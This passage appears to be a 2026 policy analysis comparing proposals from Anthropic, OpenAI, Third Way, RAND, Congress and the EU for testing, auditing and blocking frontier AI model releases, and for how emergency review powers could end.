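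In its *Advanced AI Framework* of 10 June, Anthropic (2026) goes further and would let the government block a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the idea to the Federal Aviation Administration in an accompanying essay. The framework itself is a good deal looser than aviation law, because a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. It would test for four dangers (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research), publish a risk report every six months, and regularly engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of the latest one. A government agency could act in four situations:

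- The developer or evaluator has not published the required documents.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency. One would make it go to court for a penalty instead of imposing one itself, with temporary measures available in emergencies. Another would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

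Two days later, the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's own models over a jailbreak that Amazon had found. Under the second limit, an agency could not have acted on Amazon's report alone. Unless it found one of the other violations, it would have had to wait until Anthropic or its evaluator accepted that the danger was significant. That would protect a developer from a hasty decision, but it would equally protect a developer that was wrong about the danger.

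Third Way wants every frontier model to pass a review by either CAISI or licensed private verifiers before public release. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but agencies can be slow and a White House could misuse the power. Verifiers might be quicker and further from politics, but developers would pay them. Third Way doesn't choose between the two, but wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI in either case.

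Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, address a narrower problem, which is how to make developers protect their models from theft and misuse. They studied seven American compliance schemes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and outline four approaches for AI:

- **Government standards.** Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department to inspect and penalise high-risk developers. This would give the best security and impose the heaviest burden.
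- **Approval for federal use.** Developers would have to meet security standards to sell to the government.
- **Industry certification.** A consortium would write the standards and certify companies that volunteered.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** Companies would choose their own practices, with government help, so protection would be uneven.

These rankings are judgements rather than measurements. Still, release decisions could use the graduated penalties in the strictest approach, which start with a plan to correct the problem and end with suspension. In June the Commerce Department imposed a suspension without first trying a lesser penalty.

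"Unsaid" in the table means that the proposal names nobody for the task.

| Design | Tests | Classifies | Grants early access | Routes flaws | Can block a release | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Research centres | Federal agencies | Developers and government, using NIST's criteria | Outside its two reforms | No new power | Outside its two reforms |
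| Third Way | CAISI or private verifiers | CAISI or private verifiers | Defenders go first, but who chooses them is unsaid | Unsaid | CAISI, or verifiers with government backing | Unsaid |
| OpenAI | CAISI and certified assessors | Developer | Unsaid | Unsaid | Nobody | Unsaid |
| Anthropic | Developer and independent evaluator | Developer, with the evaluator's published opinion | Developer, with government help on vetting | National cyber agency | An agency, or a court at its request | Courts |
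| Mitch and colleagues (security only) | Government inspectors or outside auditors | By security risk, not for release | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | A regulator could suspend operations in the strictest version | A disputes committee in the industry version |
| EU AI Act | Developer; the Commission may also test | Commission | Not covered | A separate law | Commission, without approving releases in advance | EU courts |

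Most of the gaps concern early access and flaws. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the launch announcement didn't explain how the clearinghouse would choose software to test, or how long participants could keep findings to themselves. Anthropic proposes funding the national cyber agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as it does now, in under seven days each. This would increase capacity, but it wouldn't settle who may see an unrepaired flaw.

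Both developers have a stake in their own plans. Under OpenAI's plan, the company would keep control of its releases, and one federal law would replace several state ones. Anthropic's plan is stricter, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The plan's thresholds weaken that charge, because the rules would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. A start-up wouldn't have to pay for an evaluator until it was large. But a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt.

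### Private verifiers and the bills in Congress

The idea of independent verification organisations has gone furthest in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers that make the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan, hire a licensed auditor every six months to check that they followed it, and give the auditor full access to records, staff and systems. CAISI would license the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

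The draft defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, which is a far lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's own framework. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day would be small for a large company, since one that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day.

The sponsors later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. As Third Way points out, the main weakness is that neither text requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block it. A developer could pass an audit in January, release a much stronger model in February and not face another audit until July.

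The case for making the verifiers private is also unclear. Khan argues that outside assessors make sense when there are too many products for a government to examine, as with cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Auditing each one twice a year would mean about ten audits. A well-funded public office could manage that, and it wouldn't depend on fees from the developers. Private verifiers would still be useful if the government's own tester came under political pressure, as CAISI did this year.

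Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act is close to becoming law. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported the FRONTIER Act's introduction on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September 11 bills carrying most of the rest of the draft had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

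*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House, but that their plans for AI are still unclear. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 House votes if every member voted, so the bill's supporters would need some Republicans.

State law is the other obstacle. The June draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and Tech Times reports that unions and consumer groups rejected it within hours. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. Khan worries that if Congress cancels state laws before CAISI has working tests, there could be years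 with neither. One existing state law, California's SB 53, requires developers to publish safety information.

### European and state law

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 92 and 93 it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

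The EU has not divided the tasks much either, since the Commission decides which models pose systemic risk, can test them and can punish their developers. The EU relies more on procedure. A developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine afterwards. These safeguards protect developers better than the American order does, although the Commission's powers are too new to show how well the safeguards work. The Act doesn't require approval before a launch, so the Commission may act on a dangerous model only after its release.

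California has considered two bills on private certifiers and auditors of AI. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection is a good incentive to volunteer, but if the certifier is careless, the people harmed by the model bear the loss. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and later versions may differ.

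Audits under Illinois' SB 315 are annual, while those in the federal draft are twice a year. The Illinois audits don't determine how widely a developer should release a particular model or who should have it first.

### Four bad cases

If a developer quietly won over its tester, the Commission could run the test again with different experts, which makes the European system the most robust against this problem. The Federation's research centres have little reason to please developers, and agencies could overrule a lenient report. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. But an agency that couldn't use its own judgement would have to accept a biased evaluator's result if the evaluator met all the formal requirements. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would help design the tests, so a test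 could be too easy even if everyone who ran it was honest.

A hostile administration is a harder problem. The Federation would leave the final decision with the same agencies. Third Way's first version would give officials a new power to abuse, since CAISI could refuse a release outright. Its second would help only partly, because CAISI would license the verifiers and the Commerce Secretary would issue the emergency orders. OpenAI would give CAISI no power to punish anyone, but CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official, who could press CAISI to change a finding. Anthropic's option of making the agency go to court is the best protection in the American proposals. But none of these three organizations explains how to limit the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June, so an official who lost under the new procedure could use those controls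 instead.

A developer that refuses to take part would defeat the Federation's plan, because the order would remain voluntary. OpenAI would make evaluation compulsory but is vague about penalties. Its most concrete sanction is to stop federal agencies from using unevaluated models, which would matter little to a company with no government customers. Anthropic proposes fines that grow with worldwide revenue and a ban on releasing further models until the developer complies. Third Way would keep the developer's model off the American market but doesn't specify a penalty. The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing to let it examine a model.

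None of the designs can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The European rules cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and the exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk, but a company with no European business has less to fear from a fine. Third Way's review would cover any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, but it would be similarly hard to enforce against one that posted its weights from abroad. OpenAI's incident reports depend on the developer being able to monitor how people use its model, which Khan notes is impossible with open weights.

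The most useful measures against such a model are in the second part of Anthropic's framework, on resilience. They include faster patching, money for open-source maintenance and replacement of old systems that nobody can update. These measures don't regulate the developer and would help no matter who built the model, so governments should pay for them whichever design they adopt.

### How temporary powers could end

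Executive Order 14409 has no end date, and most of the proposals would replace or extend it indefinitely. Third Way would put a time limit on each decision to release or block a model, but wants the system itself to outlast any administration. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. OpenAI would make evaluations compulsory once CAISI is ready but doesn't define "ready", so Congress could delay the requirement by underfunding the office. The Federation's two reforms would not change the order's duration.

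The June draft of the Great American AI Act is the exception. According to Broadband Breakfast, its audit and transparency duties and its limits on state law would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft's funding for CAISI would cover only fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Tying the duties to the limits on state law is clever because developers would lose their protection from state law at the same moment that safety groups lost the audits, giving both a reason to negotiate. But the provisions could still expire because Congress is busy or deadlocked. The law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information has lapsed twice that way since autumn 2025.

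A fixed date may not end the power. The main American law on export controls expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and continued the controls under a different law, and he and his successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The Commerce Department probably used the 2018 act against Anthropic. If Congress sets an end date for AI restrictions, it should also forbid officials to continue the same restrictions under another law.

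Congress can make a better decision about renewal if it knows what the power has achieved. Tech Policy Press observes that the June order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. A member voting on renewal today would have little evidence to judge by. The office could publish a report three months before each vote, stating how many models officials had delayed, for how long, and what defenders had repaired during the delays.

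The third possibility is to end the powers when a measure reaches a target. Anthropic's count of open-source flaws shows why the choice of measure matters. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers repaired 532 of the reported flaws, or a little over three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even with no new reports. A target of zero backlog could therefore keep emergency powers in force until 2030. A better target is for repairs to keep pace with new reports, but maintainers would still have to make more than six times as many repairs a day as they did over the summer.

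Time to patch is easier to compare across companies, but it can mislead. If maintainers repair 60% of serious flaws within five days and never repair the rest, the median for repaired flaws looks excellent, so the measure has to include flaws that are still open. Agencies and developers could also manipulate either measure. An agency that wanted to keep its powers could order more scans, and a developer that wanted them to end could report fewer flaws. CISA should therefore combine figures from several developers, and someone outside the agencies that hold the powers should check them. A repair target makes no sense for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a patch.

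For cyber restrictions, a combination of methods for ending them would work better than any one method. Congress could set an end date 18 months away, end the powers sooner if repairs of serious flaws matched new reports for six months in a row, and require a recorded vote for any extension. Testing and flaw reporting should continue afterwards because they are useful even without an emergency.

Informal practice is harder to end because it has no expiry date. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request before the order's review process existed, so officials could make the same request after the order expires. Some of the rules have also reached the public informally. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, explained on X that the 30-day limit meant calendar days and that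 the review was for major advances in cyber ability, not for every new version of a model. A later official could interpret these rules differently without announcing the change.

Customers may also keep the system going. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* advises companies to ask AI suppliers whether they take part in the government's review, and compares this to SOC 2, a voluntary security standard that buyers came to expect. Pressure from customers is fairly harmless when it encourages testing, and a supplier that loses a contract still has the right to sell its model. A private request from an official who controls export licences is much more serious. Congress could limit such requests by making each one lapse after 30 days unless officials invoke a specific legal power.
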